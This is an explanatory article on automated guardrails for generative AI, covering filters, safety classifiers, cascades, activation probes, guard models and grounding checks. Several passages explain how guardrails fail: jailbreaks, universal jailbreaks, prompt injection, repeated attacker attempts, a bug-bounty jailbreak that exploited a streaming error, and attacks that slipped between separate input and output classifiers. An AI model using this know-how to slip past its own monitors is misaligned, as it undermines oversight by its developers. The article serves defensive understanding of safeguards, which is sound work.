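# Automated guardrails for generative AI: how they work, whether they reduce risk and speed release, and where they fail

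## What automated guardrails are and where they sit

A generative AI model produces text, images, speech or code in response to a request. An automated guardrail is a separate program that checks what goes into the model, what comes out, or both, and acts when it finds something that breaks a policy. *guardscope* (2026), a study of controls on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), defines the word similarly. *What are AI guardrails?* (Krantz and Jonker, 2025), an explainer for IBM, uses it more broadly to include clean training data, encryption and company governance. Guardrails in the narrow sense are easier to test, because a developer can switch one off and see what changes.

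Developers and vendors claim that guardrails lower the risk of harm and let an AI system reach its users sooner.

### One request, from question to answer

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, uses simple guardrails to check both the user's question and the chatbot's draft reply. A component named JailbreakChecker sends the question to a large language model (LLM, the kind of model behind most chatbots) to check whether it is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. This check returns only pass or fail. The main model then drafts a reply, and another LLM call compares the draft with a numbered list of rules. According to the developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, these include rules on personal information, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The second check returns either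 an all-clear or the numbers of the rules that the draft broke.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells the same pattern as a configurable product. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the customer chooses the policies, and the service checks each request against all of them in parallel to save time. If the request breaks a policy, the user gets a prepared message and the service discards the main model's work. Otherwise, the guardrail checks the model's answer and either passes it on unchanged, replaces it with a prepared message, or masks sensitive details in it. The customer pays only for the first check if the guardrail blocks the request, but pays for both checks and the model's answer if it blocks the answer.

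The largest chatbots usually show answers word by word, so a check that waits for the finished text either comes too late or keeps the user waiting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its most capable models, describes a way around this problem for higher-risk uses. While the model writes, a classifier reads its activations, the internal numbers it computes. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer and a separate check examines the content. The answer then either resumes or stops for good.

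Input checks can also cover more than the user's message. On Anthropic's Claude Fable models, they cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

### What guardrails look for

The companies that build the most capable models worry most about giving people knowledge that helps with biological or chemical weapons, or with serious cyberattacks. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it is useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. For example, OpenAI's guardrails on Astra restrict help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, which a vaccine laboratory might well need.

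Krantz and Jonker describe filters with more ordinary targets, including an IBM filter that scans text sentence by sentence for hate speech, abuse and profanity, and others that find phone numbers, email addresses and account numbers. Companies also use guardrails to keep chatbots on topic. AWS's *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses* gives investment advice as an example of a topic a business might want to block. It also recommends checks for unsupported factual claims, such as answers not based on the documents supplied to the model. Other guardrails target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

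These tasks differ greatly in difficulty. An email address has a recognizable format, but whether a virology question is harmful can depend on who is asking and why, which may not be clear from the text. The tasks also concern different risks. A guardrail against investment advice mostly protects a company from embarrassment or liability, so evidence that it works has little bearing on whether another guardrail prevents mass-casualty attacks.

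### What happens after a hit

The mildest action a guardrail can take is to record what it detects without intervening. In *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS calls this detect mode and suggests using it to test a guardrail before exposing it to real users. The same product can also redact text, replacing a person's name with a tag, or block the text entirely. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes an intermediate option called response steering. When a classifier flags a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that change how the model responds. Anthropic also lists stopping the answer and acting against the account as options.

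Fallback sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. On the Fable models, an Opus model answers in place of Fable, with a notice to the user and a label on the reply. If the block comes partway through an answer, the developer interface can keep the text already shown and let the weaker model continue from there (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic blocks some requests without fallback, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

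Stronger measures target the person or the organization. OpenAI's guidance for developers who build on its models describes escalating measures, starting with delaying an answer while the system runs extra checks. If an organization's traffic repeatedly reaches high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the organization's access to the model. OpenAI can also block an individual end user but, according to the guidance, cannot currently reverse the block. Flagged material may also go to a human reviewer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from an industry body for leading AI developers, cites Microsoft's use of authorized employees for complex cases and lists referral to the police as a possible response to severe ones.

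The action a guardrail takes determines how much harm a mistake does. A user may hardly care about getting a slightly weaker model for one answer, but a business that loses its access has a serious problem. A check that only records what it finds, however, prevents nothing by itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that the value of monitoring in general depends on whether a signal reliably leads to a timely response.

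### Refusals, access rules and account review

Three other safeguards are easy to confuse with guardrails, partly because developers use them all together.

Trained refusals are part of the main model. During training, the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests, and no outside program is involved. To a user, a trained refusal can look identical to a block by a separate classifier. Bricken and colleagues note that Anthropic's interface reports "refusal" in both cases, and that another field shows which classifier, if any, was responsible. The difference matters when weighing evidence. On one set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested the models without their production guardrails, so the gain is evidence about training, not guardrails. OpenAI also trains its biology refusals separately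 from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests.

Access rules determine who may use a model and for what, often by changing the guardrails. Under trusted access, a developer checks a user's identity and purpose, then loosens the guardrails for that user. The effect can be large. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a software flaw is real) without Daybreak Blue, the company's trusted-access setting for cyber defenders, and 92% with it.

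Account review examines a user's history because a person can split a harmful project into steps that each look innocent, and checks on single exchanges may miss the harm. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions, then searches the summaries for patterns, such as an automated influence campaign. Suspensions and bans often result from this kind of review.

The boundaries between types of safeguard are partly a matter of convention. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, separates model-level, system-level and access safeguards, while GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* groups monitoring and access control together as "deployment-level" measures. One type of safeguard can also trigger another. Flags from a guardrail can start an account review, and OpenAI may place the account under stricter guardrails in response.

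### Errors, thresholds and attacks

Many guardrails give each text a score for how likely it is to break a policy. The threshold is the score above which the guardrail acts. Wherever the developer sets it, some mistakes remain. Take 1,000 invented requests, of which 20 are harmful:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Let through | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

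The 4 harmful requests that get through are false negatives, and the 49 harmless requests that the guardrail flags are false positives. The guardrail catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flags only 5% of harmless ones, but about three in four of its flags (49 of 65) are wrong because harmless requests are so much more common. The flag rate, the share of all traffic that the guardrail flags, is 6.5%.

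A lower threshold might catch 19 of the 20 harmful requests and flag 150 harmless ones. A higher threshold would catch fewer harmful requests but also flag fewer harmless ones. Product settings can be confusing because "high" strength in AWS's filters means a low threshold, so the guardrail blocks even content it classifies as harmful with low confidence.

Real systems make both kinds of mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's monitors caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases in one test set. OpenAI chose difficult cases on purpose, so the miss rates on ordinary traffic could be higher or lower. Claude Fable 5 produced a false positive in its first days, when the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever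 seen*. Soon afterwards the same question got a normal answer.

Each request in the table is a single try, but an attacker can try again. If a guardrail misses 20% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real attempts are not independent. A guardrail that catches one wording will probably catch close copies of it, and an attacker can learn from each failure. Still, the calculation shows why a guardrail that blocks most harmful requests can give weak protection against a determined person. The most serious case is a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain without having to be redesigned for each one.

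Developers look for such weaknesses by red-teaming, which means having people or programs try to break the system. Red-teaming measures how much effort a successful attack takes, while a test set measures how often the guardrail errs on a fixed collection of examples, so neither can replace the other.

### Lower risk and faster release, compared with what?

AWS says guardrails reduce the risk that a model returns "harmful, biased or incorrect responses". Bricken and colleagues also connect guardrails to faster model release, presenting Fable 5's broad filters as a way to bring customers the model's capabilities "faster in all other areas". Krantz and Jonker list "faster adoption" of AI by businesses among the benefits.

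All of these claims need a comparison with what the developer would otherwise have done. A developer with a finished model can release it without guardrails, release it with them, or not release it. Suppose the main model would answer all 1,000 requests if they reached it. Without a guardrail, it gives 20 harmful answers and 980 harmless ones. With the guardrail set to block, it gives 4 harmful answers and 931 harmless ones. If the model is not released, it gives none of either. Releasing the model with the guardrail therefore results in 16 fewer harmful answers than releasing it without one, but 4 more than not releasing it.

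Counting harmful answers is only a rough guide to harm. OpenAI worries less about a single biology answer getting past its safeguards than about sustained help, because it expects an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, suggests a more careful method, which uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards and then feeds that estimate into a model of how much the AI system adds to the risk. The evidence for such estimates is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses is limited, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose.

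Whether guardrails speed up release also depends on the alternative. They take time to build and test, so they delay release if the developer would otherwise have released the model immediately without protection, but they bring it forward if the developer would otherwise have kept the model from the public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, although that work also included model training and security.

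So the claims that guardrails reduce risk and that they speed release are in tension. Guardrails can lower risk compared with an unguarded release, but they hardly save time. If the developer would otherwise not have released the model, guardrails bring it out sooner but let through some harm that would not have happened. A developer can claim both benefits only against some other alternative, such as a later release with weaker protection. The right comparison is with what the developer would have done without guardrails, but outsiders can seldom observe that, and the developer has an interest in the answer.

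## How a safety classifier is built and run

Developers of the most capable models rely heavily on safety classifiers, which are models trained to score text against a policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) presents a successor that needs about a thirtieth of the computing power. Most of the changes address two problems: checking everything takes a lot of computing power, and harm is easy to hide from a classifier that checks only one side of a conversation.

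### Rules and invented examples

Anthropic starts with a list of rules in ordinary language, which it calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics cover obtaining tightly controlled chemicals, producing them and turning them into weapons. The list of permitted topics is much longer. It includes common medications, the chemistry of baking and school laboratory procedures, as well as topics that share words with forbidden ones, such as purifying natural gas. It also includes phishing scams and fake IDs, which are harmful but outside this classifier's scope. Anthropic presumably lists them so that the classifier learns to recognize chemical weapons rather than wrongdoing in general.

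The classifier needs many examples of harmful and harmless text. Anthropic generates them with a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to be helpful but not to decline harmful requests. This model writes requests across all the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to each one. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise end up among the harmful examples.

The next step, augmentation, varies the examples so that they better resemble what attackers write. Software translates the examples, paraphrases them, and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several of these changes. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless text, collected from contractors rather than users, to keep the classifier from flagging everything that looks unusual.

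This method lets Anthropic respond quickly to a new threat, because it can edit the rules and generate fresh data without waiting for real examples, which are scarce for weapons of mass destruction. But the classifier inherits the faults of the rules and of the model that wrote the examples. Sharma and colleagues warn that poor attack examples can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each generated attack draws a harmful answer from an unprotected model. At a fixed limit on false positives, the classifiers caught more attacks as the team increased the amount of data, the number of augmentations or the size of the classifier.

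The last step is fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on these examples. A developer could skip these steps and give a general-purpose model the rules in a prompt, as GOV.UK Chat does. Anthropic began that way too. It later compared its fine-tuned classifiers, built from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, with three prompted versions of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one with 32 worked examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer ordinary conversations and cost less to run. Anthropic wrote the prompts for the larger model itself, and more work on them might narrow the gap in accuracy, but the smaller model would still be cheaper.

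### Scoring an answer as it appears

The 2025 system has two classifiers. One classifies the user's whole input before the main model replies. The other reads only the main model's output and, after every token (a word or a piece of one), estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If that estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer there.

Training the output classifier is awkward because each label applies to a whole answer, while the classifier must make a prediction at every point along the way. For an answer of n tokens, Anthropic trains it to minimize this loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse:

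L = λN + B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ

N is the usual language-model training penalty for failing to predict the next token, and λ sets its weight. It acts as a regularizer, which helps keep the classifier from fitting the safety labels too narrowly. Each B is a penalty for the safety prediction at one token. If pₜ is the predicted probability of harm after t tokens, Bₜ is −ln pₜ for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. The penalty is largest for confident mistakes. For a harmful answer, it is 0.11 if the predicted probability of harm is 90% and 2.30 if it is 10%.

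There is a further complication. Once the system has stopped an answer, it cannot take the decision back. Suppose the raw scores after three tokens are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.6. The answer ends at the second token, however reassuring the third would have been. What matters in use is the highest score so far, so Anthropic gradually shifts training toward it:

pₜ = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₜ)

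Here sₜ is the raw score at token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Training can be unstable if it uses the highest score from the outset, because the classifier then learns only from the top-scoring token. Starting with the raw scores lets every token contribute early in training.

Stopping an answer midway helps only if the harmful part hasn't appeared yet. Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers that the main model had given to jailbreak attempts and cut each one at the token where the output classifier would have stopped it. Another language model classified the visible part as already containing harmful information in 117 cases (1.17%). The software around the classifier can also fail. During Anthropic's bug bounty, an implementation error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one participant's apparent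 universal jailbreak depended on that error.

In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the average input, including documents and earlier turns of the conversation, was about 19,300 tokens long, and the average output was about 600. The input classifier therefore processed about 97% of the tokens. Together the two classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the main model, which is a large increase given that hardly any requests concern weapons.

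### Putting question and answer together

An answer such as "yes, the second one, but heat it more slowly" could be about a sauce or a nerve agent. The 2025 output classifier could not distinguish the two because it received the answer without the question, while the input classifier received only the question. Anthropic had tried to cover this gap by training the input classifier to block requests that set up a code between the user and the model. Further red-teaming still found attacks that worked because neither classifier had enough of the exchange to recognize the harm.

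Cunningham and colleagues closed this gap with an exchange classifier, which judges the model's output together with the input that produced it. The classifier first scores the request alone, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the main model writes it, each time with the full request as context. To limit computation, the system caches its processing of the request instead of repeating it for every batch.

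Anthropic's existing type of input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, also worked well as an exchange classifier without special training for that role, and it replaced both older classifiers. Red-teamers found about half as many serious weaknesses per query as in the two-classifier system. The new system used 50% more computing power because a model the size of Haiku, rather than a smaller one, now had to read the answers.

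### A cheap check in front of a costly one

A cascade avoids running the costly classifier on everything. In Anthropic's version, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. The small one costs about a third as much to run as the large one, and it escalates about 10% of traffic. If running the large classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs:

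0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The small classifier accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or about 77%. Halving its cost would therefore bring the total down to about 0.27, while halving the share of escalated traffic would bring it down only to 0.38.

Cunningham and colleagues report that computing costs fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from the cascade. They had also moved the large classifier to the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 and made the software more efficient, which together made that classifier three times cheaper to run. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, a smaller saving than the upgrades produced. The cost of 0.43 calculated above implies a factor of 2.3, but the inputs are rounded, so the difference may not mean much.

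The cascade also makes the small classifier's misses more serious than its false alarms, because the large classifier never checks an exchange that the small one lets through. If the small classifier flags a harmless exchange, the large one will usually clear it without the user noticing. Anthropic can therefore set the small classifier's threshold low, and it chose one that flagged the vast majority of attacks from its internal red-teaming.

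### Reading the main model's activations

Since the screening stage makes up most of the cost, the obvious next step was to make screening nearly free. The main model already computes its activations, or internal numbers, for every token it writes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = u · aₜ + b

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, u is the list of weights and b is a constant. The result, zₜ, is a logit, a score that can be any number, positive or negative. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts it into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50% and a logit of 3 becomes about 95%.

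Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open Gemma 3 models to illustrate how much less computation a probe needs than a separate classifier. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. But only someone with access to the main model's activations can use a probe, and each main model needs its own.

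Because a probe is so simple, a single odd token can produce a high score for no good reason. In training, Anthropic therefore averages the logits over a window of 16 tokens:

mₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 10 and the other fifteen score −4, the average is about −3.1, which corresponds to a probability of 4%. If all sixteen score 2, the average is 2, which corresponds to 88%. A high probability therefore requires sustained evidence. In live use, Anthropic replaces the window with a running average that gives older tokens progressively less weight, so that the system has to store only one number between tokens.

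The mismatch between labels and predictions returns here as well. Imagine two conversations with the same harmless opening, only one of which later turns harmful. A loss that treated every token equally would push the probe toward a prediction of 50% throughout the opening, although nothing in it is dangerous. Anthropic instead uses a softmax-weighted loss, which gives each token its own weight:

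L = Σ wₜBₜ, where wₜ = exp(mₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(mₖ/τ)

Bₜ is the same kind of penalty as before, and τ, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. With smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3, for example, the third token gets 99.8% of the weight. If the conversation is harmful, the probe therefore receives almost no penalty for scoring the first two tokens as harmless, and if it is harmless, nearly all the penalty comes from the false alarm at the third token. This weighting suits a system in which one flag is enough to end an answer.

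The team tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both worked best. Reading all the model's layers, rather than a selection, lowered the success rate to about 1.4%. When every classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, the probe did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which would be a problem for scientists if the probe were used alone.

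In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, it does not. The probe monitors every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

For example, if the probe gives a 95% probability of harm and the classifier gives 30%, the logits are 2.94 and −0.85. The combined score is 1.24, or about 78%, so a very high score from the probe can outweigh a moderately low one from the larger classifier.

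### When two checks miss the same things

Averaging a score that takes little compute with a more accurate one may make the result worse, depending on how much their errors overlap.

Suppose that either of two checks can block a request, and each misses 10% of harmful ones. If their errors are independent, the second check catches 90% of what the first one missed, and the pair misses 1%. If the second check misses half of what the first one missed, the pair misses 5%. In the worst case, both checks miss the same requests, so the second adds computation but no protection.

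In a cascade, by contrast, the system blocks a request only if both stages flag it. Two stages that each miss 10% of harmful requests independently would together miss 19%, because the first lets through 10% and the second lets through a tenth of the remaining 90%. Independence instead helps with false positives, since both stages must wrongly flag a harmless request before the system blocks it. These effects are why the screening stage needs such a low threshold, and why it matters that Anthropic's final system keeps the probe's score in the decision instead of discarding it after escalating the exchange.

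Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap with a rank correlation, which compares how two classifiers order the same texts from least to most suspicious. On red-teaming exchanges, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers of different sizes did. Consistent with this, averaging the probe with the Haiku-based classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while pairing the two separate classifiers brought only a modest gain and took more compute.

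The second result is more useful because the misses matter most, and a rank correlation covers all the exchanges. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used for testing, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. But they did this for every pair, and equal weights worked nearly as well when combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier.

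A plausible explanation is that the probe uses what the main model has already computed about the text, which may include a meaning that the wording disguises. A separate classifier has to infer the meaning from the words alone.

The two checks are only partly independent. Both learned from the same invented examples, and another Anthropic classifier supplied the labels used to train the probe. If the rules leave out a dangerous topic, neither check has been trained to flag it. The correlation was also measured on attacks that people had already tried, mostly against other versions of the system. An attacker who knows about both checks can look for an attack that gets past both.

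### Compute and refusals in production

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, setting the computing cost of the older design at 100:

| System | Relative compute | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

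The last drop in compute is about what one would expect. The exchange classifier used 150 units, and the newer Haiku version uses about a third as much, so running it on all traffic would take around 50. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and 5.5% of 50 is 2.75, not far from the reported 3.5. If the older design still added roughly the 23.7% estimated in 2025, the new system would add less than 1% to the compute needed to run the main model. This is a rough guess because both the main model and the classifiers have changed.

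In one experiment, a probe and classifier together beat the Haiku-based classifier alone at a hundredth of its cost. The savings were smaller in production, where 5.5% of traffic was escalated. At that rate, the system can be at most about 18 times cheaper than running the Haiku-based classifier on all traffic, unless the escalated exchanges are unusually short.

The final system refused 0.05% of requests, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the older design when the 2026 team rebuilt it and ran it on production traffic. The paper contrasts its 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the 2025 system, which makes the improvement look nearly eightfold. But the 0.38% was the increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The final system also refuses more than the two intermediate ones, at about 500 requests per million compared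 with 380 for the exchange classifier and 360 for the cascade.

Refusal rates for the older design have varied widely. An early prototype, which Anthropic built to be as hard to break as possible, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. After the team lengthened the list of permitted topics, adjusted the thresholds and made other improvements, the rate for the same broad group of weapons was about 1.74%. The 0.38% was for chemical weapons alone. Rules and thresholds can evidently change the refusal rate far more than the choice of architecture does, so a low rate is little evidence of a good classifier unless the system also catches attacks. The final system did best of the four at catching attacks in red-teaming.

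These rates include justified refusals, so they are flag rates rather than false positive rates. The final system's rate comes from a month of shadow deployment ending on January 1, 2026, in which the system scored live traffic without acting on it. Of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 550, and the system would have refused 5. More than 99% of the probe's alarms would therefore not have led to a refusal. That would be intolerable if every alarm meant a refusal, but it adds very little burden in a cascade.

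### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI has also used a cascade, but its first stage checked the topic of the content, whereas Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts from the start. In OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5, released in 2025, the first tier was "a fast, topical classifier model" that determined only whether content was related to biology, according to the GPT-5 system card, which Cunningham and colleagues quote. If it was, a classifier that used more compute ran next.

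Detecting that a conversation is about biology is easier than detecting that it is dangerous, and a topic filter can do it without training on the latest attacks. But the filter sends homework on cell division to the second tier along with requests about pathogens, so the compute it saves depends on the users. On a general chatbot, where most conversations have nothing to do with biology, it can save a lot. In a tool for biologists, it would escalate nearly everything, and the cascade would use more compute than running the second tier alone.

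OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's approach. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations to detect cyber abuse, and the system that pauses GPT-6 Astra's answers also relies on such a classifier. Both companies use the main model's activations for a first screen that takes little compute.

For Astra, OpenAI also improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations. An exchange classifier can connect a question with its answer, but not with what the same person asked in a different conversation. In tests involving self-harm and violence, OpenAI used a safeguard named "safety context" that combines warning signs from several conversations.

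The main model's trained refusals are a second layer of protection behind the classifiers. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, provides evidence on how the two layers behave separately. SecureBio tested the model before its release in November 2026. When OpenAI switched off its biology classifiers for the test, an early version of the model rarely refused the requests in one benchmark, unlike GPT-6 Astra in the same condition. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused them all along, so a test of the complete system would have missed the problem.

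## Ready-made guard models, rules and fact checks

Few organizations can build guardrails the way Anthropic and OpenAI do. A company that rents its main model usually can't use a linear probe because it can't read the model's activations, and it seldom has a research team to produce training data. So it buys or downloads ready-made guardrails, which range from prompt-injection detectors to fact checks.

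### Patterns for personal data

The simplest guardrail searches text for fixed patterns. A developer describes each pattern in a formula called a regular expression, and the guardrail returns every match so that other software can mask it or block the message. Red Hat, a business software company, offers a tool that checks inputs and outputs for regular expressions or for markers specific to the customer's field, according to Red Hat Research Quarterly.

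Suppose an insurer wants to keep policy numbers out of its chatbot's answers. Each number has two capital letters followed by six digits, so the rule is `[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{6}`. In the draft answer "Your policy KD204417 renews in May", the guardrail replaces KD204417 with a tag. It would also mask AX100250, the model number of a customer's boiler, and it would miss "KD 204 417" because of the spaces. The insurer can change the rule to allow spaces, but will then get more accidental matches.

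Pattern rules take almost no computing power and always give the same result for the same text, which makes them easy to audit. But they match only the form of the text, so a regular expression can't recognize that "the woman who runs the bakery opposite the station" identifies a person.

### Guard models with a built-in policy

Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian are families of guard models. Their developers fine-tuned these language models to classify text and published them, so organizations can run them on their own computers. The input is a user's message, a chatbot's reply, or both. The output is usually a word or two. Llama Guard returns "safe", or "unsafe" with codes for the kinds of harm it found. ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian answer yes or no.

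A one-word verdict can still provide a score. The guard model computes a logit for every word it might write next, including both possible verdicts, and the developer can turn those two logits into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

If the logits are 1.2 for "unsafe" and 0.4 for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 69%. The guard would output "unsafe", but the message would still get through if the threshold were 80%.

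If a landlord asks a chatbot to write an advertisement saying that families from a certain country need not apply, a guard model will probably return "unsafe" with the code for hate or discrimination. If the landlord asks for an advertisement saying that the flat has no damp, the guard returns "safe" even if the walls are wet, because nothing in the text shows that the claim is false. A guard model also won't enforce a rule that its developer never included. For example, a shop may not want its chatbot to recommend a competitor, but no general list of harms covers that.

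Some guard models let the user replace the built-in categories. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) explains that Llama Guard 4 applies Meta's categories unless the developer supplies others, and its researchers used the rules of the social network Bluesky instead. Replacing the categories can help a model catch more misuse. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested guard models on misuse spread over several steps, with false positives capped at 10%. Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of the harmful cases with its own categories and 89% with the benchmark's. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from the Chinese company Alibaba, caught 69% with its own policy.

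Results also depend on which text the guard receives. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Llama Guard at two points in a robot control system. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.68% of harmless cases at the perception stage and 18.39% when it checked the robot's detailed plan. The paper attributes the difference to the plan's verbs for physical actions, which look riskier out of context.

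### Models that read the policy at run time

A classifier trained on labeled examples never receives the written policy, so it has to infer the rules from the examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download in two sizes, takes the policy as input along with the text to classify. It returns a verdict and the reasoning that led to it. Developers can therefore change the policy by editing it, without retraining the model (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

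One of OpenAI's suggested uses is finding posts about cheating on a video game forum. The forum's policy might be: "Flag posts that explain how to gain an unfair advantage in online matches. Allow complaints about cheaters, and tricks for the single-player story." If someone posts a way to get unlimited ammunition in the story, the model should allow the post and cite the second sentence of the policy. Without that sentence, it might well flag the same post. If the trick also works in online matches, the model can't determine that from the post, and its reasoning for allowing the post will look just as sound.

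OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can be more accurate than a policy-reading model, and that reasoning about every text is slow and costly. A policy-reading model is a good choice when a risk is new or changing, or has few examples, but a trained classifier is often better for a stable risk on a busy service.

The distinction between built-in and supplied policies is fading. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small guard model from NVIDIA that has its own list of harms but also accepts a custom policy. The model can return a quick verdict or write out its reasoning first. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral as models trained to apply whatever policy the user supplies.

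In September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe AI launched Jev, one of a related class called decision models. Jev takes text and questions about it, and returns a choice, a score or a probability. For a customer's message and the question "Does this ask for help with violence?", it might return 0.04. It writes no text, so the developer gets no reasoning to check. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports that TypeSafe published no model card (the usual summary of how a developer built and tested a model), and that it warns in its documentation against using Jev to count, compare dates or do arithmetic. Rivals released their own decision models within weeks. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists products from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI, and Microsoft also released one.

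### Rules for the conversation

NeMo Guardrails, a free toolkit from NVIDIA, controls the course of a conversation. The developer lists the kinds of message users might send, with a few sample phrasings of each, and writes "flows" that set what the chatbot does next. When a message arrives, the toolkit finds the samples closest to it in meaning, and a language model uses them to classify the message. If a flow covers that kind of message, the chatbot follows it. Otherwise, the language model chooses the next step.

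A bank could define a message type called "asks for investment advice", with samples such as "Which shares should I buy?", and a flow that replies with a fixed sentence and a human adviser's phone number. If a customer asks "Should I put my savings into shares?", the system sends that reply and the main model never drafts an answer. Whether a customer who writes "My savings are earning nothing, what would you do?" gets the same reply depends on how well the message matches the samples.

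The output here is a step in the conversation. Because the bank wrote the reply, it knows what the customer will read whenever the flow applies. The flow doesn't control what the main model writes about permitted topics, so developers usually add a guard model to check those answers. NeMo Guardrails can call one as part of a flow.

### Comparing an answer with its sources

Many business chatbots first search the company's documents, then write an answer from what they find. A grounding check takes the documents, the question and the answer, and estimates whether the documents support the answer. The checker is usually a language model or a smaller classifier trained to recognize when one text follows from another. Amazon's guardrails product includes such a check.

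Suppose the staff handbook contains this sentence: "Employees with at least 12 months' service receive 16 weeks of parental leave at full pay." An employee asks about parental leave, and the chatbot replies, "You get 16 weeks at full pay from your first day." A grounding check that tests each claim separately would find that the handbook supports the 16 weeks and the full pay but contradicts "from your first day." The system could then withhold the answer or have the main model rewrite it.

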